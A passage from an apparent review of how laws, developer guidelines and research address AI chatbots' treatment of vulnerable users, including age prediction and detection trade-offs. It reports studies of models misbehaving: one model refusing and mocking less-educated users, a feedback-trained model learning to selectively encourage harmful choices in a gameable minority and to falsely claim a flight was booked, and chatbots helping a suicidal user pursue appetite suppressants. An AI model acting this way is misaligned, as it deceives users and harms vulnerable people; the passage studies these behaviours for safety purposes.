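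- All twelve require a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. This responds to the person's situation, whatever group they belong to. Oregon also requires further intervention, based on clinical expertise, if the user continues to express such thoughts.
- Ten of them, all except those of New York and Rhode Island, give minors additional protection, for example from sexual content and from manipulation that makes them emotionally dependent.

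Most of the laws that protect minors apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this duty to cases where the risk of sexual content justifies it. Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

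New York has since gone further. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October that prohibits a dozen kinds of companion feature for users under 18. For example, a chatbot may not flatter a child, encourage them to keep secrets, or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general can then sue developers who break it. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a memo in which the law's sponsor objected to chatbots that act sad when a young user stops talking to them, which makes the user feel guilty and stay longer.

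A law meant to protect children can also change which features adults get. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that companies will have to remove the restricted features for users in New York or establish that a user is an adult. In effect, a company must treat everyone as a child until it has evidence that they aren't. This might benefit a lonely adult who would otherwise get constant flattery, but it might also annoy a novelist who has to prove her age before a chatbot will play a jealous character.

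In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans are poor ways to protect children, and prefers transparency, safeguards against documented harms and better tools for parents. Tools for parents could endanger a child whose parent is abusive. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to a federal bill partly because families differ.

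California took another approach in September 2026 with a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they have tried to eliminate those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The law still singles out children, but it requires developers to identify the dangers instead of relying on legislators to list them in advance. As with Goodin's principle, the duty falls on whoever has the most control.

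Congress has made less progress. The House passed a package of child-safety measures in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced its own proposals, which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

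Contracts that children or their parents accepted without much thought may prevent children from enforcing such laws. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a bill from November that would stop companies from using arbitration agreements to keep cases out of court when a minor has been harmed online. The hearing on the bill concerned the gaming platform Roblox, not chatbots, but Goodin's objection to bargaining away special responsibilities would apply to both.

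### Europe's proposal on emotional dependence

China has banned services that induce emotional dependence in users generally, whereas the EU proposes to start with minors. The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. According to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), chatbot providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This duty would apply to general-purpose chatbots as well as companions if minors can use them. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would also stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms.

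The proposal defines who it protects by age, but it describes the danger as a relationship that develops over time. It could therefore cover an AI companion that tells a child every evening that it missed her, even if no single message would break a rule on harmful content.

Deciding when attachment becomes dependence is difficult. Roeingh points out that a child may find comfort in a chatbot without obvious harm, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Developers would have to predict which designs will cause dependence before releasing them. They would then have to monitor the effects, although the smallest companies would be exempt from monitoring. The proposal doesn't expressly cover how developers train their models, even though training can make a chatbot agreeable and affectionate without anyone adding a feature to make it so.

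By default, a chatbot would also be unable to use what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without memory, a companion chatbot is less likely to seem like a friend who knows the child. But if a girl mentions suicidal thoughts, the chatbot needs access to that information the next day. The safety exception covers this case, but probably not a gradual change, such as a child mentioning her friends a little less each week.

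If the rule took effect immediately, existing AI companions would also lose stored information about the children who use them. Legislators should therefore phase it in, just as a company should withdraw a companion gradually.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' rules for their own chatbots can leave more to judgment than laws usually do. Askell and Carlsmith list "the vulnerability of those involved" among the factors that affect how much weight Claude should give to a potential harm, but don't define it. They also expect Claude to take more care in consumer products, because vulnerable people are more likely to be using it there than when a programmer connects to the model directly. The type of product therefore works like one of Xu's priors.

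The constitution also warns against paternalism. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and not to dilute its help out of caution. They also worry that if Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might come to see itself as caring more about avoiding blame than about the person. If they are right, a fixed script for vulnerable users could make a model less caring in other conversations too.

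Askell and Carlsmith accept that relying on judgment makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. If Claude asks one widower whether he has been sleeping and doesn't ask another, neither man can point to a rule that Claude broke. The list of factors also risks double counting. Claude should consider how likely and severe a harm is, and a person's vulnerability usually matters because it makes harm more likely or severe. If vulnerability is meant to matter for any other reason, the constitution would have to explain why.

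OpenAI has a clearer rule for teenagers. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The models should put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals such as intellectual freedom. They should also encourage teenagers to seek support from people offline, and avoid talking down to them or treating them as adults. OpenAI had already told its models not to encourage emotional reliance in users of any age.

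An age limit is easier to state and audit than a general instruction to consider vulnerability, but it ends protection abruptly. A girl who is struggling the night before her eighteenth birthday will still be struggling the next morning, when the principles no longer apply to her. OpenAI also relies partly on age prediction, so a teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult may not get the extra protection.

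Character.AI restricts access by age. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This removed a danger for teenagers who were becoming dependent on the characters, but it also took companions away from teenagers who already depended on them.

### Whom the texts leave out

These texts protect the 15-year-old best, but most are designed to prevent him from becoming dependent, and few specify what a company owes him once he is. The surgeon's grief might count as a misfortune under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, but only if a company is trying to sell her something. The state laws require a chatbot to refer her to help if she expresses suicidal thoughts, but provide much less guidance on how it should treat her if she doesn't.

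The lawyer belongs to a group the AI Act names, but an assistant that misreads a contract isn't exploiting his blindness. The Commission says a product doesn't exploit disabled people merely by being inaccessible. He needs rules on accuracy and accessibility, which the ban doesn't include. The woman on benefits gets little from consumer law or chatbot laws, because she isn't buying anything or talking to a chatbot. She has more to gain from the GDPR and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

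| Text | Account of vulnerability it assumes | People it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Groups defined by age, disability, or social or economic situation | Lonely or grieving adults outside those groups; people harmed by a system that distorts nobody's behaviour |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Groups, as exceptions to the average consumer | Capable adults going through a crisis |
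| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Universal for the design of websites and apps; groups and personal circumstances in the test for vulnerable consumers | People who aren't consumers; on prices, customers whose difficulties the trader doesn't know about |
| GDPR, as Malgieri reads it | Layers | People affected by a system that doesn't process their data |
| US state laws on companion chatbots | Universal for disclosure, situational for suicide risk, group-based for minors | Adults who are becoming dependent but aren't in crisis; people whom users talk about |
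| EU KIDS Act (proposal), chatbot rules | Minors as a group, with dependence as the danger | Adults who become dependent |
| Claude's Constitution | None stated; the model judges each case and takes more care in consumer products | People whose vulnerability the model fails to notice |
| OpenAI's under-18 principles | Users aged 13 to 17 as a group | Adults with the same difficulties; teenagers whom the software takes for adults |

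## How AI systems treat vulnerable users: the evidence

AI developers tell their models to take care with vulnerable people, and some laws now require it. Researchers have begun to measure how the models treat these people. Most of their studies use invented users, because few people outside the AI companies can examine many real conversations. The studies also look almost exclusively at users, so they show little about people who are affected by AI without using it, like the woman on benefits.

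### The same advice for people in different circumstances

Chatbot advice that is sound for most people can be dangerous for some. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safe for Whom?* with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They based questions about health and money on real Reddit posts, choosing questions that anybody might ask. People with experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for one of these clients.

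The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. The drop appeared in both health and finance and with all three models. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point for the health answers and hardly changed for the financial ones.

A chatbot might advise someone with credit card debt to put every spare dollar towards the card with the highest interest rate. That is reasonable for someone with a steady salary, but could leave someone with irregular pay unable to afford her insulin. The models in this experiment had no information about the clients, so they gave everyone the same answer. It suited some people badly, but not because the models treated vulnerable people worse than others.

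Users could help by saying more about themselves. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They asked regular chatbot users which facts they would mention and the professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two groups largely agreed, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for a health question. With these facts included, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4 but was still about a point below the score for a generic user. A chatbot might close more of the gap by asking a question before it answers, but the experiment did not test this because each conversation ended after one reply.

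Nobody checked o3's scores against those of human experts. It may have marked down almost any answer to a person with enough problems, whatever the answer recommended. Each topic also had only three clients at each level of vulnerability. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, though its direction was consistent.

### When a model knows something about the user

Chatbots can also become less accurate when users tell them about themselves. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, on about 1,800 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short biography of the person asking before each question. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education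 or a non-native English speaker than with no biography. Accuracy fell most when the person was both.

Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when the prompt included no user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read its refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of them. Claude told some users that a question was too technical for someone from their small village, but answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers suspect that training had discouraged the model from answering people it might mislead. If so, the refusals are an example of pathogenic vulnerability, because a precaution meant to protect people left them less informed.

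These results may exaggerate the problem. An AI model wrote most of the biographies, some of which were close to caricature, and few people describe themselves before asking a science question.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested newer models without the biographies, so the models had only the user's English to go on. They took real requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, and used an AI model to translate them into English of varying quality. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight (downloadable) models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but when a request had a limited vocabulary or was badly organised, the reply tended to have the same weakness.

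Improving one aspect of a request's fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. If the effect is the same at each step, going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add 0.1 to 0.4 points. The difference is small, but people who struggle to write in English may also struggle to notice that a chatbot has written them a weak letter.

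Zhou and colleagues looked only at first replies, and the AI model's quality ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters. They also measured something different from what Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured. Their results suggest that less fluent users still get somewhat worse help, but do not show whether newer models refuse or mock people who mention that they left school early.

### Training on users' approval

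A model could also learn to treat vulnerable people badly because some of them reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rated sensible advice higher, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged them.

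Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else good advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, so it got the most approval by telling the two groups apart. It used details in the users' backgrounds, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on their therapist. When the researchers removed those hints, the model still learned to target gameable users as long as some other detail distinguished the groups.

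Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the change completely when 2% of users were gameable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's results on such tests but did little to stop it encouraging gameable users. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in another, where a travel chatbot had learned to falsely claim it had booked a flight when the booking system failed, adding the filter led it to learn to talk users out of the trip instead.

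Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed the gameable ones to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that training on user feedback can make a model target a small minority, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. It also gives developers a reason to check results for small groups separately, since a model can score well on average while harming one user in fifty.

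### Vulnerability in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* has the most extensive evidence on real users. Anthropic and outside researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or doing things that went against their values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential". They also rated four factors that might make it more likely:

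- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, isolation or a major upheaval in the user's life;
- attachment, meaning a strong emotional bond with the AI system;
- reliance, meaning that the user needs the system to get through the day;
- authority projection, meaning that the user puts the system's judgment above their own.

About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises and badly impaired judgment. These conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 300,000 of them. OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT count people instead of conversations. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at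 the time, so each figure represents at least 1.2 million people.

The more vulnerable the user, the more often a conversation had disempowerment potential. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. For example, some users sent a partner a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Others acted on a conspiracy theory Claude had confirmed. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people may not realise they have been misled, or may not go back to tell the chatbot.

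Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, signs of actual harm became more common as each of the four factors increased. This link was strongest for authority projection and attachment, and weaker for vulnerability.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave above-average ratings to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of these users had noticed and regretted it.

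Training models directly on these ratings could cause the problem that Williams and colleagues describe. Developers often use a preference model, which scores replies by what people tend to prefer. The researchers tested one on 360 invented conversations by having it choose the best of up to 32 replies. Its choices didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so it didn't strongly reward them, as users' ratings might have, but it didn't discourage them either.

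### The person's condition or their relationship with the chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* gives some support to accounts that base vulnerability on dependence rather than a person's condition, because attachment and authority projection describe how a user relates to the chatbot. At two in the morning, the surgeon would probably score high on vulnerability and low on attachment. The 15-year-old is content, so he would score low on vulnerability, but his attachment might put him at greater risk of the harms in this study.

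If the boy likes his AI companion, he will probably give it a thumbs-up, so the company itself has to look for harm instead of relying on his ratings.

But the results don't fit Goodin's account exactly. Of the four factors, reliance is the closest to what he means by dependence, and it wasn't one of the two with the strongest links. A user can treat a chatbot as an authority without needing it. The study therefore supports examining a user's relationship with the chatbot more than it supports any particular theory of dependence.

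The data are also correlational. Perhaps bereavement makes people lonely, loneliness makes them attached to a chatbot, and the attachment leads to harm. In that case the person's condition would still be the root cause, and helping bereaved people early would prevent the rest. Or attached users may tell the chatbot more about their lives, so researchers see harms they would miss in other people. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone from distress to attachment.

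The study measured disempowerment, which does not include some of the worst things that can happen to a person in crisis. A man who is thinking of killing himself, for example, may have accurate beliefs about his life and no attachment to the chatbot. The researchers accept that immediate safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis. A person's condition therefore matters a great deal in an emergency, even if it predicts slower harms less well.

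### Agreeing that the world is unfair

A person's condition can also change what a request means. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 with a scripted user who has felt like dying that day and has been treated as past their prime since turning thirty. Depending on the version, the user then asks which luxury item would make them look impressive, where to meet someone famous to date, or how to lose weight. In the weight-loss version, they add that they are considering appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery.

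All three models told the user that getting these things wouldn't solve the underlying problem, on average in 93% to 96% of conversations. Claude never went on to help the user pursue them for status, but GPT did in 91% of conversations and Grok in 99%.

Lee uses the term "adaptive capitulation" for replies in which a model agrees that the world is treating the user unfairly, then uses that to justify helping with something it has just advised against. Lee distinguishes this from flattery because the model doesn't agree that the purchase will help. The clearest examples came from Grok, which told the user asking about weight that people look down on "excuses, not scales", then supplied a meal plan and compared the costs of drugs and surgery.

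Helping was not obviously a mistake in every case. People who are sad may still want a handbag, and GPT told the user that a bag wasn't the problem before suggesting a plain one if they could afford it, which seems a reasonable way to treat an adult. Detailed advice on appetite suppressants is harder to defend when the user has felt like dying that day. Lee also criticises Claude for withholding all practical help, because this treats the user's goal as illegitimate. Lee would rather a chatbot added one brief remark inviting the user to see the problem differently, without arguing against what they want. Nobody has yet tested whether this works.

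Lee produced the study's 900 conversations by running each of the three scripts 100 times on each of the three models, using a setting that keeps random variation low. The results therefore describe only how these models responded to these scripts. The models' responses may also reflect different assumptions about the user's gender, since some of Grok's suggestions, such as a Rolex Submariner, seemed meant for a man.

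### Tests of 2026 models in a crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues compared companion apps with general-purpose chatbots. They simulated 960 conversations of 20 turns each with products available between May and July 2026. An AI model played six people in Singapore, including teenagers and an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour, such as making suicide seem normal or replacing professional care.

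| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85% to 92.5% |

The worst result came from a Character.AI character called "Therapist". Companion apps often responded without judgment, but they were far less likely than general-purpose chatbots to direct users to help. Even Claude Sonnet 5 did something harmful at least once in 46.7% of conversations. A chatbot has more chances to make a mistake in a long conversation. If 3% of its replies contained a mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 46% of twenty-reply conversations would contain at least one.

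Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm. When the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, GPT-5.5's rate on the table's measure fell from 23.3% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Improving only a model's ability to detect vulnerable users could therefore leave them in as much danger as before.

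Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they didn't check how GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured GPT-5.5, since OpenAI made both. The differences between products are so large that such a bias probably doesn't explain most of them, although it could affect the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

Twenty turns are also too few to show how someone becomes dependent on a chatbot over months. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety tests, covers children who rely too much on AI. It found that models had persistent trouble with situations involving relationships and dependency, but it tested only single messages in English. So researchers know more about how chatbots handle emergencies than how they handle growing attachment.

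Developers' own tests show large but unsteady improvements. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score for handling emotional reliance rose from 0.507 in August 2025 to 0.976 in October, and its mental health score from 0.273 to 0.926. These tests used difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. In August 2026 OpenAI added its first separate tests for users under 18. Anthropic found that its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of self-harm, compared with 97.2% for the earlier Opus 4.1.

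Later Claude models did worse in some respects. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse at responding to some users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model on claude.ai. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on tests that included user wellbeing, and that instructions on claude.ai again improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Other companies that build products on these models write their own system prompts, so a person in crisis may get less protection in those products unless the companies have added similar instructions.

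## Recognising vulnerability in a conversation

A model has to detect that a person is in crisis before it can take extra care with them. How much information it needs about its users depends on which account of vulnerability its developer has adopted.

### What a system would need to know

On the universal view, a system doesn't need to know anything about the individual. For example, a chatbot that suggests a break to everyone after two hours can't overlook anybody. But because everyone gets the suggestion, it has to be one that hardly anyone would mind.

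Applying a list of vulnerable groups requires one fact about the user, such as their age. Facts like this change slowly or predictably, so a company can establish them once and use them in every later conversation. But unless the list includes widows, it doesn't help with the surgeon, who belongs to the same groups now as she did the week before her husband died.

To identify layers of vulnerability, a system needs several facts and some idea of how they combine. "I haven't slept" means little from a student at exam time, but more from a surgeon who was widowed three weeks ago and is due to operate at eight. *Situating Vulnerability* lists cues that a chatbot could look for, including users asking it to confirm a suspicion, handing over important choices to it, and becoming distressed when it is unavailable.

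One late conversation can't show that a user has come to rely on a chatbot, though six months of them might. Even then, the system can measure how much someone uses it but not what else they could turn to. The blind lawyer may use his assistant for eight hours a day, but if he could switch to another reader tomorrow, he may still depend on its maker less than the 15-year-old does after one hour.

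The woman on benefits never talks to the system, so the agency would have to look for signs of trouble in its own records.

### Ways of finding out

The simplest way to recognise vulnerability is to rely on what users say about themselves. A user who mentions that she is blind, or that her father died on Tuesday, has chosen what to reveal, and a chatbot can usually believe her. This method fails with people who have a reason to lie, such as 12-year-olds who want an adult account, and with people who don't think anything is wrong. According to *Situating Vulnerability*, users who are becoming dependent usually feel that things are going well.

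A company can also ask for a photograph of the user's face or an identity document. These are harder to fake than a date of birth, but they only help with facts that a face or a document can show, and neither can show whether the user is lonely.

A third method is to infer a person's condition from what they write. Strümke and Slavkovik (2022), in *Explainability for Identification of Vulnerable Groups in Machine Learning Models*, describe models that predict depression, self-harm and anorexia from social media posts. They also cite a warning that many such models were trained on stand-ins for a diagnosis, such as characteristic online behaviour, and worked poorly in other settings. Today's language models probably read such cues better, but a developer can't know how much better without comparing the models' guesses with clinicians' findings.

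Memory lets a system also consider what happened in earlier sessions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that a message can seem harmless on its own but worrying as part of a pattern. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* explains that a specialised model writes brief factual notes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

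### OpenAI's age prediction

ChatGPT's age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, combines several of these methods. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use the account to estimate whether it belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about.

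Since August, OpenAI has automatically put users the model estimates to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter rules on content and on the chatbot acting like a friend. The estimate can change, so OpenAI may later move an adult into this version. She can leave by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days and gives OpenAI only her date of birth or an estimate of her age. OpenAI then stops predicting her age.

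In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI said that it would treat users as under 18 whenever it was unsure of their age. This default is reasonable because an adult in the teenage version loses some features and can complain, while a child in the adult version may come to harm and has little reason to tell anyone. But the default makes some adults prove their age, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that users who were placed in the wrong version saw this as an invasion of privacy.

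OpenAI has not published the system's error rate. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so that rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

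More recently, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts they had registered as adults. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13 (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

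The testers were posing as teenagers and may not have used their accounts at the hours teenagers do, so the system might have identified a real 13-year-old sooner. Still, a user who keeps saying that she is 13 has given fairly strong evidence of her age. The test also shows a weakness in OpenAI's default, which applies only if the system registers uncertainty about a user's age, and so doesn't protect a child whom the system confidently classifies as an adult.

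### Why most flags would be wrong

Severe vulnerability is much rarer than being under 18, and this makes it much harder to detect reliably. Suppose 1 in 300 conversations involves it, which is about the rate researchers found among Claude's users. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest. In 300,000 conversations, the results would be:

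| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No severe vulnerability | 14,950 | 284,050 | 299,000 |
| Total | 15,850 | 284,150 | 300,000 |

Only 900 of the 15,850 flags (about 6%) are right. The detector is reasonably good, but there are 299 non-cases for every real case. If it detected minors equally well, and one user in ten were a minor, two-thirds of its flags would be right.

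A detector that catches 90% of the real cases can wrongly flag only about 1 in 3,000 of the other conversations if nine in ten of its flags are to be right. Developers can reduce wrong flags by raising the threshold, the score at which the detector flags a conversation, but it will then usually miss more of the people it is meant to find.

### Mild and severe responses

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. With these numbers, there are about 17 false alarms for every real case, so a response does more good than harm if it helps a person in trouble more than about 17 times as much as it harms someone who is fine.

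Gentler wording probably passes this test. If the detector flags a man who is only tired, he gets a slightly softer answer about his tax return and may not notice. A lockout almost certainly fails, because it would cut off 14,950 people who are fine, some of them in the middle of something urgent. It might not help the other 900 either, because they would lose someone to talk to when they most need it.

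Calling the police is worse still. *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025), BrainAI Pro's summary of OpenAI's early plans, says the company might involve law enforcement in rare cases when a user under 18 was in distress. If a company called the police for every flag from the detector above, they would visit about 17 people who were in no danger for each person who was. Some of those visits would be frightening, and a few could be dangerous.

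A severe response therefore needs more evidence than a flag, and the easiest way to get it is often to ask the user. Suppose a chatbot asks every flagged user whether they are safe tonight, and 80% of the severely vulnerable users say no, along with 2% of the others. Then 720 severely vulnerable users and 299 others say no, so about 71% of those who say no are severely vulnerable. The question does little harm to people who are fine. But 180 of the 900 severely vulnerable users would say they were safe, so the chatbot should go on treating every flagged user gently, whatever they answer.

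People can also check flags, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 5.3 million of them daily. If each took a minute to read, the company would need about 11,000 reviewers working eight hours a day without a break. So a company that wants human review has to use a much stricter detector first.

OpenAI employees review all flagged content before the company warns a parent, and the company aims to send the alert within an hour of the prompt, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026). Human review should protect families from many false alarms, but alerts about real cases may not reach parents. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), more than a dozen new accounts were used to talk explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour at a time, and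 no parent account received an alert.

The institute did receive four alerts on accounts it had used for weeks of testing, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. It concludes that alerts depend more on a user's history than on how serious a message is. That is possible, but four alerts are too few to establish it. OpenAI also told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others for longer.

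Even a correct flag can lead to the wrong response. One of the institute's invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A detector would have been right to flag her distress, but the alert might well have gone to her father. Choosing a safe response requires identifying what threatens a person as well as detecting that they are at risk.

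### The protection paradox

Finding out more about people would make these responses safer, but it carries its own risk. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "protection paradox" in which a system must collect and classify intimate facts about vulnerable people to protect them, which exposes them further.

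Their example comes from research on YouTube. A journalist wanted stricter rules for family vlogs, in which parents earn money by filming their home life. The journalist asked Martinez Pandiani to use AI to measure how often the children on one popular Dutch channel appeared, what emotions they showed and how often they were partly undressed. The results might have helped the children, but producing them would have meant running software over the children's faces and bodies and creating a guide to the most intimate scenes.

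The comparison with chatbots isn't exact, because the children hadn't approached the researchers, whereas a chatbot's user has already told it about her troubles. But a label exposes her further even if it contains nothing new. A thief, a court or a curious employee would have to read hundreds of pages to learn that she was suicidal in March, unless the company had written "suicide risk" beside her name. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues explain that the GDPR gives health information special protection even when an organisation has only deduced it from other data.

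Other people's exposure grows too. To find the minors among ChatGPT's users, OpenAI has to estimate the ages of adults as well.

A company can also use the same inference to exploit people. Strümke and Slavkovik cite a leaked Facebook document that discussed identifying users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure" and how to target moments when young people needed a confidence boost. A companion app that detects when a user is lonely could use that information to encourage her to phone a friend or to offer her a subscription.

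Two of the other dangers that Martinez Pandiani and colleagues identify would also apply to chatbots. First, a label fixes a story about someone. If a note says that a user was suicidal in March, a chatbot may treat her question about paracetamol in June as a warning sign when she only has a headache. Second, people adapt to what a system measures. A boy who learns that certain words alert his parents will stop using those words, and the detector will miss him.

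"Paradox" may be too strong a word, since some protections require no information about individuals, and a suicidal person may gladly give up some privacy to get help. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues reply that the problem goes beyond the familiar trade-off between privacy and protection, because the people who claim the authority to protect others are extending the surveillance that made protection necessary. Their argument seems most convincing when the protector also profits from the data, as an AI company may.

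### Inferring less and forgetting sooner

Inferring only what the response requires can reduce the exposure. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues decided to measure only whether a child was on screen, which was enough to support a claim about child labour. They planned to run the software on their own servers, without tracking individual children, and to publish only totals for unnamed channels. *Situating Vulnerability* recommends the same restraint for chatbots. If a man says that his neighbours are poisoning him, the chatbot only needs to recognise that agreeing with him could be dangerous, not decide whether he has psychosis.

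*Situating Vulnerability* says that assessments should expire, users should be able to dispute them, and companies should prefer responses they can reverse. Age prediction meets the last two conditions fairly well, because users can see in their settings whether ChatGPT treats them as adults and can correct a mistake with a document. A wrong guess about someone's state of mind is harder to correct, since no document proves that a person isn't suicidal.

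When records expire, a slow increase in reliance can go unnoticed. Suppose a user talks to a companion chatbot for 30 minutes a day and adds two minutes to that every week. After a year she is spending 134 minutes a day, more than four times as long as at the start. But records covering only the last four weeks would never show a rise of more than about eight minutes. OpenAI's temporary notes have a similar limitation. They could help ChatGPT remember on Thursday that someone was in danger on Monday, but they probably wouldn't show that she had gradually stopped mentioning her friends.

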